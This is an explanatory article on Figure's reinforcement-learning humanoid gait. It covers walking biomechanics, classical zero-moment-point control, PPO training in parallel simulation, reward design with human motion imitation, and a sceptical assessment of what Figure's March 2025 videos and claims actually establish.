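# Figure's natural humanoid walking learned with reinforcement learning

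## How humanoid robots walk and how a walk can be learned

Figure, a Californian company founded by its chief executive, Brett Adcock, builds humanoid robots, which have two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. Its Figure 02 robot stands about 170 cm tall, weighs 70 kg and can carry 20 kg, according to BMW Group (2024), which tried the robot out in a car plant in South Carolina. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, a short post with videos from March 2025, describes a neural network that makes this robot walk with heel strikes, toe-offs and swinging arms. Humanoid robots had long walked slowly and flat-footed, in something closer to a crouch, because of how engineers calculated their steps. Figure instead used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which a computer adjusts a controller to increase the numerical reward it receives.

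### The human walking cycle

A gait is a repeating pattern of limb movements. One cycle of human walking runs from the moment a foot lands to the moment the same foot lands again. That foot is on the ground for about 60% of the cycle (the stance phase) and in the air for the other 40% (the swing phase). The other leg does the same thing half a cycle later, so both feet are briefly on the ground twice in every cycle.

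Stance begins with heel strike, when the right heel touches the ground in front of the body with the knee nearly straight. The sole rolls down flat, the leg takes over the body's weight, and the left toes leave the ground. The body then passes over the standing leg like an upside-down pendulum, and the trunk reaches its highest point about when the feet are side by side. After that, the right heel rises while the toes stay down, and the left heel lands ahead. Push-off happens around this time, as the calf muscles and their tendon straighten the ankle and drive the front of the foot against the ground. *Simulation Analysis of Impulsive Ankle Push-Off on the Walking Speed* places it at 45–65% of the cycle. Stance ends with toe-off, when the right toes leave the ground. The knee folds so the foot clears the floor, the leg swings past the other one, the knee straightens again, and the heel comes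 down.

The Achilles tendon stores energy gradually during stance and releases it in a burst that supplies up to 91% of the ankle's power at push-off, according to Kiss, Buchmann and colleagues (2025), in *Passive knee flexion increases forward impulse of the trailing leg*. Biomechanists have long disagreed about what this burst does. Some think it throws the rear leg forward into its swing, while others think it redirects the whole body, which is moving downward at the end of one pendulum arc and has to move upward at the start of the next. These views may conflict less than they seem to, because the swinging leg is part of the body and its momentum counts towards the total. In measurements that Kiss and colleagues cite, taken at the speed where people switch from walking to running, the rear leg gained 22.2 newton-seconds of forward momentum during push-off while the rest of the body lost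 7.8, for a net gain of 14.4.

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) attributes roughly 40–50% of the positive power in human walking to the ankle, a similar share to the hip, and only 14–17% to the knee. A crouching robot reverses this pattern because its knee motors must hold up the body at every moment.

Each arm swings forward with the opposite leg because the moving legs twist the body about its vertical axis, and the arms twist it the other way. In *Regulation of whole-body angular momentum during human walking*, Negishi and Ogihara (2023) had ten men walk at about 1.1 m/s, with their arms swinging and then with their arms folded. They calculated what share of the rotation in the separate body parts cancelled out within the body. About the vertical axis, it was 0.64 with arm swing and 0.20 without. Speed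 and stride length hardly changed, so people don't need to swing their arms to walk. But swinging them does save effort. *Influence of arm swing on cost of transport during walking* cites studies in which people used more energy when they kept their arms still. Researchers have not settled how far the arms swing passively like pendulums and how far muscles drive them.

### Walking by calculation

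For decades, engineers made humanoids walk by calculating each step in advance from a simplified model of the body. Miomir Vukobratović and Davor Juričić introduced the central idea in 1968, and it later became known as the zero-moment point. This is the point where a single force could replace all the ground's pressure on the sole, with no tendency to tip the foot forwards, backwards or sideways. The foot stays put as long as the point lies inside the outline of the feet on the ground, and starts to tip over the edge of that outline when the point reaches it. A walking program therefore plans body movements that keep the zero-moment point well inside that outline.

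Planning with every joint of a humanoid at once was too slow to do while walking, so engineers replaced the robot with a linear inverted pendulum: one lump of mass on a weightless leg, moving at a constant height. Its motion follows a short equation,

$$\ddot{x} = \omega^2 (x - p), \qquad \omega = \sqrt{g/z},$$

where $x$ is the horizontal position of the mass, $p$ the zero-moment point, $g$ gravity and $z$ the height. If the mass is ahead of $p$, it accelerates further ahead. In other words, the robot is falling, and it has to put a foot somewhere. The model also gives the place, which roboticists call the capture point:

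$$\xi = x + \frac{\dot{x}}{\omega}.$$

A foot that lands on the capture point brings the body to rest above it. For a mass one metre up, $\omega$ is about 3.1 per second, so a robot drifting forward at 0.5 m/s has its capture point 16 cm ahead of its centre of mass. If the foot lands in the wrong place, its distance from the capture point doubles about every 0.22 seconds. Jerry Pratt, a roboticist at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, says in Scientific American's *The Clumsy Quest to Perfect the Walking Robot* that a person has less than a third of a second to get a leg into place before the fall becomes serious.

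The knees bend partly because the hips stay at a constant height. Someone with stiff one-metre legs who takes 75 cm steps has hips at 100 cm in the middle of a step and at about 93 cm when both feet are down. A robot that keeps its hips level has to stay at the lower height all the time, so it has to bend its knee in the middle of the step, when a person's leg would be straightest.

But that can't be the whole explanation. In *Straight-Leg Walking Through Underconstrained Whole-Body Control*, Griffin, Wiedebach and colleagues (2017) calculated, for these same dimensions, how far off the forces would be if the robot's height varied anyway. The error was 2.7 cm, which ordinary feedback can correct.

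The harder problem is the knee. Controllers of this kind convert a desired foot movement into joint speeds, and the conversion fails when the leg is straight. If the thigh and shank are each 40 cm long, shortening the leg at 0.1 m/s requires the knee to turn at 0.5 radians per second when it is bent by 60°, and at 5.7 radians per second when it is bent by 5°. When the knee is straight, no finite speed is enough. Engineers call this a singularity, and *Robot Kinematics* (2022), which works through a similar example, gives it as the reason that legged robots keep their legs slightly bent. A straight knee also makes balancing harder, because its motor can hardly change the force on the ground and the ankle has to make nearly all the corrections. Griffin and colleagues set out to make a robot walk with straight legs, but they could not reduce the knee bend below 0.3 radians (17°) because the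 robot could no longer control the pressure under its feet well enough to walk.

These robots kept their feet flat because of the zero-moment point. A full sole gives the point plenty of room, while a robot on its toes has only a line or a single spot to balance on. With a flat rear foot, however, the trailing leg can't lengthen by rising onto its toes, so the robot must either take a shorter step or squat. *Capture Point Trajectories for Reduced Knee Bend using Step Time Optimization* (2017), by the same team, explains that slow walking makes squatting more common because the robot often has to crouch before it can reach its next foothold. These robots did walk slowly, and many used what Scientific American describes as quasi-static stability, which treats walking almost as a series of poses in which the robot could stand still.

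A calculated controller can still produce a human-like gait. Griffin and colleagues got Atlas, a large hydraulic humanoid, to walk with much straighter legs and with toe-off, mainly by letting the controller find the height of the body and the tilt of the rear foot instead of prescribing them. On flat ground Atlas took 35 cm steps at 0.26 m/s, while the men in Negishi and Ogihara's experiment took steps of about 67 cm at 1.1 m/s. Some of that gap was due to Atlas's hydraulic pump, which limited how fast the legs could move, but the robot also balanced less well than it did with bent knees. Crouching therefore improved control but used more energy, which was a sensible trade-off for a machine that breaks when it falls.

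The older methods were hard to scale, which eventually pushed the field toward other approaches. Choi and colleagues note that a modern humanoid's many joints, the variety of commands it must obey and its complex contacts with the ground are hard to fit into a simplified model. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GaitSpan*, describe the older methods as stable and robust but tied to fixed gait schedules and to controllers that engineers design task by task.

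### Learning a walk from reward

In reinforcement learning, a neural network called the policy turns sensor readings into joint commands. Training adjusts the network until its commands make the robot walk, without anyone specifying the individual steps.

What goes into the policy at each instant is the observation. For a humanoid this usually means proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints and body motion without cameras, together with a command such as "forward at 0.8 m/s". What comes out is the action. In most systems it is a target angle for every joint, which a simple spring-like controller then converts into motor torque. This typically happens 50 times a second. After each action the training program computes the reward, a single number that might be higher when the robot's speed is closer to the command. The aim of training is a policy with the largest possible expected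 sum of rewards, counting later ones for less:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 steps a second, a reward 1.4 seconds away counts half as much as one now. This is far enough ahead to account for falls, since a stumble takes about a second or two to become one. Training programs end an attempt when the robot falls, so it loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. A lurch that gains a little speed now but topples the robot half a second later therefore reduces the sum of rewards, even without a specific rule against lurching.

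Heels, toes and arms appear nowhere in the formula. Whether they move as a person's do depends entirely on what engineers put into $r_t$.

Researchers have usually improved the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each update, the computer freezes the current policy and lets the simulated robots walk with it briefly, recording every observation, action and reward. The actions include some deliberate randomness, so one robot might bend its knee a little more than the policy's average and another a little less. A second network, the critic, estimates how much discounted reward a robot could expect from each recorded situation. An action has a positive *advantage* if things then went better than the critic estimated, and a negative one if they went worse. The computer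 changes the policy slightly to make the actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less so. It goes over the same recordings several times, then discards them and starts again with the new policy.

"Proximal" refers to a brake on the size of the change. The recordings describe what happened under the *old* policy, and they become a poor guide once the new one behaves very differently. PPO therefore maximises

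$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)\right],$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, making it more probable still earns nothing extra in that update. If a change goes in the wrong direction, on the other hand, the formula counts the damage in full. The brake matters a great deal in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the average was 0.82. Without any brake it was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than the random one it had started from.

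### Thousands of robots on one chip

PPO needs a lot of data because it discards its recordings, so researchers simulate thousands of robots at once. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) made this approach popular with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. For each update, 4,096 simulated ANYmals walked for 24 time steps, or about half a second, which gave 98,304 recorded moments. After 1,500 updates, the policy could handle slopes, rough ground and stairs. A single physical robot would have had to walk non-stop for 34 days to gather as much experience. Simulation and training together took under 20 minutes on one workstation graphics processor, and a policy for flat ground took under four minutes. Earlier learned controllers for four-legged robots had needed 12 to 120 hours.

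Graphics processors suit the job because they do the same arithmetic on thousands of items at once, and all 4,096 robots obey the same physics. Older set-ups ran the physics on the computer's main processor and the neural network on the graphics processor, so data had to move between the two at every step, and the transfer could take up to 50 times longer than the graphics processor's own share of the work. Running the physics on the graphics processor also removes that transfer. *Booster Gym* (2025), a training framework for humanoids, likewise runs simulation, rewards and network training all on the graphics processor.

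Many robots walking briefly give more varied data than a few walking for longer, because they can be on different terrain and at different points in their stride. A single robot's situation barely changes in a fiftieth of a second, so the computer learns little from the second of two moments that close together. For a fixed amount of data, however, using more robots means recording a shorter stretch from each. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered once the stretches fell below about half a second, presumably because they ended before the consequences of an action appeared. They found the best compromise between speed and quality at 2,048 to 4,096 robots.

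At the 2021 rate, one chip can simulate a year of walking in about three and a half hours. Figure reports simulating thousands of robots and generating years of data in a few hours, which is normal practice for 2025.

Training times have since fallen much further, even for humanoids, which are harder to balance than ANYmal. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained two humanoid models, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk over rough ground and withstand pushes in a quarter of an hour on a single consumer graphics card. They replaced PPO with "off-policy" algorithms, which learn repeatedly from old recordings. In November 2026 Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, cut the time for the G1 on rough terrain to 2.5 minutes on one data-centre processor and 46 seconds on four. Their program also trains a network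 to predict how the robot will move next and uses that network to compute how the policy should change, whereas PPO has to estimate this from random variations. In the same test PPO did not reach the target within an hour, but the software's developers had set that target for a faster algorithm and set a lower one for PPO. The times exclude start-up and compilation, which can take up to three minutes, longer than the training itself. Bohlinger and Peters have so far run these policies only in simulation.

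## What Figure announced and showed in March 2025

Figure published its post about the new walk on 25 March 2025, without a research paper. The post deals only with walking, unlike Figure's September 2026 release, Helix 2.5, which is a model for household tasks.

### Figure's claims

Figure says it trained the controller entirely in simulation, collecting years of experience in hours. Popular Science's *Fancy humanoid robot no longer walks like it urgently needs a toilet* reported that this took days. The difference hardly matters, because thousands of simulated robots walking in parallel accumulate years of experience quickly, whether or not they walk well.

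Each virtual robot in Figure's simulation had its own physical parameters, so one might have been a little heavier and another might have had weaker motors. The simulation put them on different terrains and made them trip, slip and take shoves. A single network learned to control all of them, so it couldn't succeed by exploiting the quirks of one body.

The network relies on proprioception and has no vision, so it needs external commands to tell it where to go. Helix, Figure's model that used cameras, controlled only the upper body at that time. In January 2026, Figure combined vision, object handling and walking in one system, described in *Introducing Helix 02*.

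Figure warns that a policy trained with reinforcement learning may settle on a strategy that lacks the features of human walking. To avoid that, it rewarded the simulated robots for imitating human walking movements, called reference trajectories, which is why the walk has heel strikes, toe-offs and arm swing. Other rewards encouraged the robots to keep to the commanded speed, use less power, and stay upright on uneven ground or when pushed.

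The company then ran the policy on physical robots with no further training, which engineers call zero-shot transfer. It credits this to the varied simulated bodies and to a feedback loop on the robot that corrects the motors' torque at least a thousand times a second. Figure acknowledges that policies trained in simulation are guaranteed to work only on simulated robots. But it claims that its policy copes with differences between robots, changes in floor friction and pushes, and that it produces the same human-like walk across the whole Figure 02 fleet. Its main evidence is a video of ten Figure 02 robots all running the same network without adjustments. Figure says this gives it hope that the process will scale to thousands of robots.

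### Reasons for wanting a human-like walk

Figure explains briefly that a humanoid is useful because one general machine can do many of the things people do, and that over time it wants its robot to move more like a person. This is more an aspiration than an argument, since a robot could carry parts around a factory perfectly well in a crouch.

There are better reasons for walking like a human than the ones in the post. Straighter legs and a proper toe-off could allow longer steps and demand less of the knee motors than a crouched walk does. This may not save energy, because much of the efficiency of human walking comes from muscles and tendons that Figure 02 doesn't have. Human movement is also a useful starting point for training. A two-legged robot could cross a floor at 0.8 m/s in countless ways, many of them ugly or hard on the motors, and a human example narrows the search to gaits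 similar to one that works well for the human body.

A humanlike walk may also affect how people respond to the robot. Popular Science cites research suggesting that people respond more warmly to robots that seem more human and can hold a conversation, and are less inclined to attack them. That research concerns more than gait, so it supports Figure's choice only loosely. A more direct example is one reviewer's reaction to the robot's previous walk, which he disliked so much that he could hardly pay attention to anything else.

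### The old walk and the new one

Figure introduced Figure 02 on 6 August 2024, according to *Figure 02 robot can learn from its mistakes and correct itself* (2024), and the launch video showed it crossing a factory floor. Lance Ulanoff described the scene in TechRadar's *Sorry, Figure AI, but your robot won't be cool*. The legs seemed permanently bent at about 15°, the soles stayed parallel to the floor, the arms hardly swung, and the steps were halting and very slow. Ulanoff asked why the company had shown the robot walking at all.

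This closely matches the flat-footed crouch that calculated walking controllers produce. The angle is also close to the 17° at which Griffin and colleagues had to stop straightening Atlas's knees. Ulanoff was judging by eye, so the match is weak evidence, but it suggests that Figure's robot had the usual problem.

In the March 2025 videos, the robot lands on its heels, pushes off from its toes and swings its arms in time with its legs. The videos also compare the old walk with the new one. TweakTown's *Figure's robots now walk a little less like C-3PO* found the difference clear, but called it a subtle improvement and thought the gait still looked mechanical. Popular Science judged the stride imperfect but better than what Figure's robots had shown a month earlier, especially in the heel and lower leg.

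Live Science headlined its article *Watch eerie video of humanoid robot 'army' marching naturally*, but in the text it more cautiously called the video "promotional" and described the robot as moving "somewhat naturally". In *US startup Figure's humanoid robot walks naturally like a human*, Ngo (2025) wrote that the new gait had replaced the rigid, mechanical movements of earlier models, but drew on another news site's report.

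All these journalists worked from Figure's post and footage, so they can't confirm anything about how the robot performs off camera. They can reasonably judge whether the walk looks natural, but they already knew which walk was new and that Figure called it natural. A fairer test would have been to show people both walks without labels and ask which looked more human. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends comparing two robot controllers by alternating between them in one session without telling the evaluator which is running.

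### What the post leaves out

Figure gives no walking speed. This is the most surprising omission, because speed is easy to measure and slowness was one of the main complaints about the old walk. In 2017 Atlas had toe-off and fairly straight legs but walked at about a fifth of an ordinary human pace, so a robot can have both and still be too slow to be useful. A viewer could estimate the speed from the video and the robot's height, but would have to assume that the footage runs at normal speed.

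The post also gives no count of falls, and no distance or time over which anyone looked for them. It gives no measurement of energy use either, although Figure rewarded low power consumption in training. Without that measurement, readers can't tell how much power the robot saved, or whether requiring a human-like style offset some of the saving.

Other omissions would stop another laboratory from repeating the work. Figure does not give the size of the network or the reward weights, which determine how much speed the policy trades away to imitate a person more closely. It also doesn't identify the source of the reference trajectories for human movement, which could have come from one person, many people, or an animator.

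Figure also does not describe the conditions of the physical tests. It writes that the policy withstands pushes and changes in friction, but not how hard the pushes were, what floors it tried, or how often the robot stayed up. The footage compares the old walk with the new one, but Figure gives no measurements of the two controllers on the same course. Figure says its method "consistently delivers robust real-world performance", but readers cannot check the claim of consistency.

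Six months before the post, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommended that evaluations of learned robot controllers include a definition of success fixed in advance, the starting conditions, the number of runs, a statistical analysis, and a description of how the robot failed. They were writing for researchers, and many research papers didn't meet this standard either. A company announcing a product has no duty to meet it, but readers can believe the announcement only as far as its evidence supports it.

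### How much a video of ten robots can prove

A video of a physical Figure 02 landing on its heel and pushing off from its toes establishes that its motors, joints and feet are capable of this gait. That was worth showing because humanoids had long shuffled with bent knees. Software probably accounts for most of the change, since the robot in the earlier, clumsy walk was also a Figure 02, but Figure does not say whether it altered the hardware in between.

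Viewers can't check some of Figure's claims from the video, including whether all ten robots are running the same network and whether an engineer adjusted it beforehand. Remote control is another common worry with robot videos. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, the robotics researcher Dipam Patel advises viewers to assume that a robot may be remotely controlled unless the company says otherwise. Somebody may well have been steering Figure's robots, but that matters less here than it would in a video of a robot folding laundry. Figure's claim is about the network that turns a walking command into joint movements, and a person with a joystick could not easily control those movements directly.

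A bigger concern is that Figure may have selected its best footage. James Vincent, a journalist who toured humanoid factories for a magazine feature, told Science Friday in December 2025 that many company videos are selectively edited or presented. There is no evidence that Figure hid any falls in this video, but there is also no way to know how many takes it needed.

Showing ten robots does give some evidence of how reliably they walk. If all ten walked in one unbroken shot and each had a 50% chance of not falling, only one take in 1,024 would succeed on average. If each had a 90% chance, about one take in three would succeed. A clean group shot is therefore good evidence that the robots don't fall constantly, but they could still fall on one outing in ten, which would be far too often for a factory.

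Ten robots are also a small sample from which to predict the behaviour of thousands. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, works out how much a perfect record proves: after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as low as 83.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For an unbroken run of $n$ successes, this lower limit is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n},$$

the success rate at which such a run would happen only 2.5% of the time. With ten robots it comes to 69%. So even if Figure had picked its ten at random, up to three in ten of its other robots might need adjusting before they walked properly. The true share is probably much smaller, because the robots are copies of one design, but that is a reason from engineering and the video adds little to it.

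The same reasoning applies to time. If ten robots each walk for a minute without falling, those ten minutes of evidence can't rule out an average of one fall every 2.7 minutes. To show that a robot falls less than once per eight-hour shift on average, Figure would need about 30 hours of walking without a fall. Both estimates assume that falls happen at random and at a steady rate. With ten robots, Figure could have collected those 30 hours in three.

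Comparing the old controller with the new one would take more trials if the only measure were success or failure. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per controller. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, reports that a difference that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish takes only 18 when evaluators score each attempt on a continuous scale. Walking suits this approach well because the engineers could measure speed, power and the force of each footfall on a continuous scale in every run.

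A short clip can mislead even when nothing in it is false. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a pair of robot arms that had to flip a pancake and then put it on a plate. One controller flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but completed the whole task in only four. If videos of those runs had ended with the flip, every run would have looked like a success. A shirt-folding controller succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, but after someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight new attempts, although the shirts started in the same positions as before. These robots used their arms rather than their legs, and Figure trained its policy on varied conditions partly to avoid this kind of fragility, but success on one floor still doesn't establish how well a robot will walk on another.

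People tend to fill such gaps by assuming the robot is capable. Jonathan Hurst told Ars Technica that viewers who see a humanoid dance assume it can do everything else a dancing person could do. Hurst cofounded Agility Robotics, a rival of Figure, so he has an interest in people doubting other companies' videos. But a natural walk seems especially likely to encourage this assumption, because someone who walks smoothly can usually also climb stairs, step over a cable and catch themselves on a wet floor, while a robot with the same walk might not be able to.

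Sergey Levine, a Berkeley computer scientist who cofounded another robotics company, says in the same article that the real measure of a robot is "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" outside the laboratory. Figure has since published an evaluation of this kind for household work, testing Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes that the robot had never entered. A task counted as a success only if the robot finished all of it without a safety intervention. Helix 2.5 had a success rate of 56%, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical model that had not first learned from recordings of human behaviour, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026). Figure ran the evaluation itself, but it reported what it counted as a success and how often the robot failed. The March 2025 post has no such numbers for the walk.

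## How rewards and recorded human motion shape the gait

### Why speed and balance aren't enough

If the reward covers only speed and balance, training does not favor a human walk over shuffling, stamping, hopping or dragging a leg. A robot commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s fully meets the command with any of these gaits, as long as it moves forward at that speed without falling.

*Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) describes a humanoid that was trained with three basic reward terms and learned to move by jumping with both feet together. The reward didn't discourage this because the robot was still following its commands. The most reliable fix was to add a reward for having only one foot on the ground.

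Policies learn to shuffle for a similar reason. Most reward terms are higher when a robot stands on both feet than when it steps, so a policy scores well by staying as close to standing as its speed command allows. Short, low steps also come first in training, because a robot that can barely balance will fall if it tries a long stride. Since PPO changes the policy only slightly at each update, training can settle on the shuffle and never reach longer strides. Robots stamp simply because nothing in the reward penalizes it. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), simulated four-legged robots trained without the reward's energy penalty learned to tap their feet on the ground at a high frequency, which could burn out real motors.

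Engineers can write a reward rule against each bad habit. A common one subtracts 0.4 each time a foot lands and adds the number of seconds it spent in the air, so a 0.3-second step loses 0.1 and a 0.5-second step gains 0.1. This discourages tapping, but a robot can still earn the bonus by lifting its feet high and putting them down flat, with its arms hanging still. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) wrote that such rules take a lot of human insight and often improve the gait only modestly. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) cites more successful work, in which reward design and gradually harder training alone produced symmetrical two-legged walking, but says this approach has trouble producing a consistent style.

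### The rewards Figure names

Figure added human reference trajectories to the reward, alongside terms for speed, power use and robustness. It has not published its formula, but a typical one would be

$$r_t = w_v\, r_t^{\text{velocity}} + w_m\, r_t^{\text{imitation}} + w_b\, r_t^{\text{balance}} - w_p\, P_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the power the robot is using and each $w$ is a weight that engineers choose.

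The velocity term usually lies between 0 and 1. DeepMimic uses $\exp(-2.5\,e^2)$, where $e$ is how far the character falls short of the commanded speed in metres per second. A character moving at the commanded speed scores 1, one 0.2 m/s too slow scores 0.90, and one 0.5 m/s too slow scores 0.54. Small errors reduce the score only slightly, so the policy has some room to give up speed for other goals.

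Fu and colleagues calculate mechanical power by multiplying each motor's torque by the speed of its joint and adding up the results. But a motor that holds a bent knee still does no mechanical work, even though it draws current and heats up. A penalty on mechanical power therefore penalises a crouching robot too little, and engineers who want straighter knees may need to penalise torque as well. Figure says it optimised "power consumption" but doesn't explain how it calculated this.

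Robustness comes mostly from the pushes and rough ground in the simulation, because the robot loses all later reward if it falls. Many reward formulas also favor an upright trunk, and training programs often end the attempt before the robot hits the floor, for example once it leans more than about 46° to one side.

### A worked example

The weights determine which gait earns more reward. The following numbers are invented and assume that both gaits balance equally well, so the balance term does not affect the comparison.

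| | Shuffle | Human-like walk |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity score | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Power used | 250 W | 300 W |
| Power penalty at 0.001 per watt | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| **Total without imitation** | **0.70** | **0.60** |
| Imitation score | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Imitation reward at weight 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.45 |
| **Total with imitation** | **0.90** | **1.05** |

Without the imitation term, training favours the shuffle, which keeps to the commanded speed more closely and uses less power. With the term, the human-like walk scores 0.15 higher than the shuffle. The two gaits score equally at an imitation weight of 0.2, and the human-like walk scores higher at any weight above that. The result also depends on the power penalty. With the imitation weight at 0.5, a penalty of 0.004 per watt would make the scores equal again, and a higher penalty would make training favour the shuffle.

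Falls matter even more, because the policy maximises the sum of rewards over time. At 50 time steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a shuffle earns a total of 90 and a human-like walk earns 105, provided neither ends in a fall. If the human-like walk always ended in a fall within about four seconds, the shuffle would earn more.

Too much weight on imitation can also cause trouble when a robot is shoved sideways, because the step it needs to take isn't in the recording and taking it reduces the imitation reward. Engineers usually have to find the right weight by trial. *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation* (2023), which used imitation rewards to give a humanoid a natural gait, chose the constants in its reward terms experimentally.

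### Fitting a human recording to a robot

Before a robot can imitate a person, engineers have to convert a recording of the person's motion into movements for a body with different bones, joints and weight. This is called retargeting. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for it called General Motion Retargeting.

An engineer first lists which parts of the human skeleton correspond to which parts of the robot. The program lines up the two bodies in a resting pose, then scales the human positions to the robot's size, using a separate factor for each body part because a robot's arms may be short relative to its legs. For every frame of the recording, it then searches for the reachable joint angles that bring the robot closest to the scaled human pose. It does this in two passes. The first pass matches the direction of every body part but only the positions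 of the hands and feet. The second starts from that result and matches all the positions. The answer for one frame becomes the starting guess for the next. Finally, the program shifts the whole clip up or down so that the robot's lowest point touches the floor.

Most faults come from the scaling. Suppose a person with 90 cm legs moves their hips 45 cm forward over a planted foot. A robot with 60 cm legs and the same joint angles moves its foot back only 30 cm relative to its hips. If its hips still travel 45 cm, the foot that should stay planted slides 15 cm. Shrinking the hip movement by the same proportion as the legs removes the slide, and Araújo and colleagues found that scaling this movement uniformly was crucial.

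Recorded motion in which a foot slides is a bad example to learn from, because a real foot can't glide forward while it carries the body's weight. The policy therefore has to give up either some imitation reward or some grip. Other common faults are feet that float above the floor or sink into it, legs that pass through each other, and joints that jump suddenly between frames. Floating makes heel strike particularly hard to learn, because the imitation reward then favors keeping the heel in the air when it should land.

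To find out how much these faults matter, Araújo and colleagues retargeted 21 human movements to a Unitree G1 humanoid with three methods, and added a fourth version retargeted by the manufacturer. They trained a separate policy on each result and counted how often the simulated robot reached the end of the movement. The robot always finished a 33-second walk, whichever version they used. One two-minute dance failed every time with an older method that had sunk the robot into the floor, but succeeded at least 99% of the time with the others. In a stop-and-go run, a different method had passed the robot's legs through each other, and the robot finished only 20% of the time, compared with 98% for the new method.

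Ordinary walking therefore seems fairly forgiving in terms of falls, but a policy can reach the end of a clip without moving much like the original person. Twenty viewers compared retargeted clips with the human originals, without knowing which method had made each clip, and found the new method more faithful than the two older public ones.

Retargeting is still improving. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (Marew, Park and colleagues, 2026) searches for joint angles that keep the robot from sinking into the floor or hitting itself. It then tests doubtful clips in simulation, using a controller with realistic motor limits, and discards any that the robot can't perform. The first stage processes 9,156 frames a second, compared with 48 for General Motion Retargeting. At those speeds, 100 million frames would take three hours instead of 24 days, although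 a project that only needs a walk can manage with minutes of recordings. *ReActor* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to retarget movements inside a physics simulation. This reduces sliding and floating but doesn't eliminate them, because the method doesn't strictly force the robot's feet to touch down when the person's do.

Another option is to build the conversion into the reward, as Taylor, Bashkirov and colleagues (2021) did at Sony with a robot 30 cm tall in *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement*. They rewarded the robot for pointing its limbs in the same directions as the person's, since a thigh can tilt forward by 20° whatever its length. But they also rewarded it for keeping its sole parallel to the floor during contact, which discourages heel strike and toe-off. A reward term like this can make a robot walk flat-footed even when it learns from a human recording.

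Figure doesn't describe how it retargets human motion to its robot. Figure 02 is about as tall as an adult, so recordings of people would need less scaling than they would for a small robot, but its joints and weight distribution would still differ from a person's.

### Following a recording frame by frame

There are two main ways to turn a retargeted recording into an imitation score. Peng and colleagues developed the older one in DeepMimic for animated characters in a physics simulation. It compares the character with the recording at every moment.

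The policy receives a clock value called the phase, which runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and then starts again. For a walk, the clip is a single cycle lasting 1.26 seconds. At each moment, the training program looks up the recorded pose for the current phase and calculates four scores between 0 and 1: how well the joint angles match, how well the joint speeds match, how close the hands and feet are to their recorded positions, and how close the centre of mass is. The imitation score is

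$$r^{\text{imitation}} = 0.65\, r^{\text{angles}} + 0.10\, r^{\text{speeds}} + 0.15\, r^{\text{hands, feet}} + 0.10\, r^{\text{centre}}.$$

Joint angles count most, with

$$r^{\text{angles}} = \exp\Big(-2\sum_j \theta_j^2\Big),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the difference at joint $j$ in radians. Suppose the person in the recording lands with the toes raised by 20° and the character lands with its foot flat. If everything else matches, the angle score drops from 1 to 0.78, which takes 0.14 off the imitation score at that moment. Nobody has to write a rule about heels, because the recording already contains the heel strike. The same goes for toe-off and arm swing.

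Two further techniques make the training work. Each attempt starts at a random point in the recording, so the character practices the middle of a stride long before it could reach that point by itself. An attempt ends as soon as the trunk or head touches the ground, so that most of the computing time isn't used to simulate fallen characters.

One weakness of this method is that the recording plays with fixed timing, so if a shove delays a step by a fifth of a second, the robot loses reward until it catches up. A single clip also has only one speed, but a useful robot has to walk at whatever speed it is told. In *Generate, Track, Improve*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) address the speed problem with a library of 252 repeating movements on flat ground, covering walking, turning and running. They compute these from human recordings using a physics simulation, and the robot can physically perform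 each one at exactly the intended speed. They say that methods of this kind still give clean results with little tuning of the reward, provided the reference motions are available.

### Scoring the style of a movement

The adversarial motion prior (AMP) does not use the clock. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell human recordings from the policy's movements, and rewards the policy for movements the discriminator can't distinguish from human ones.

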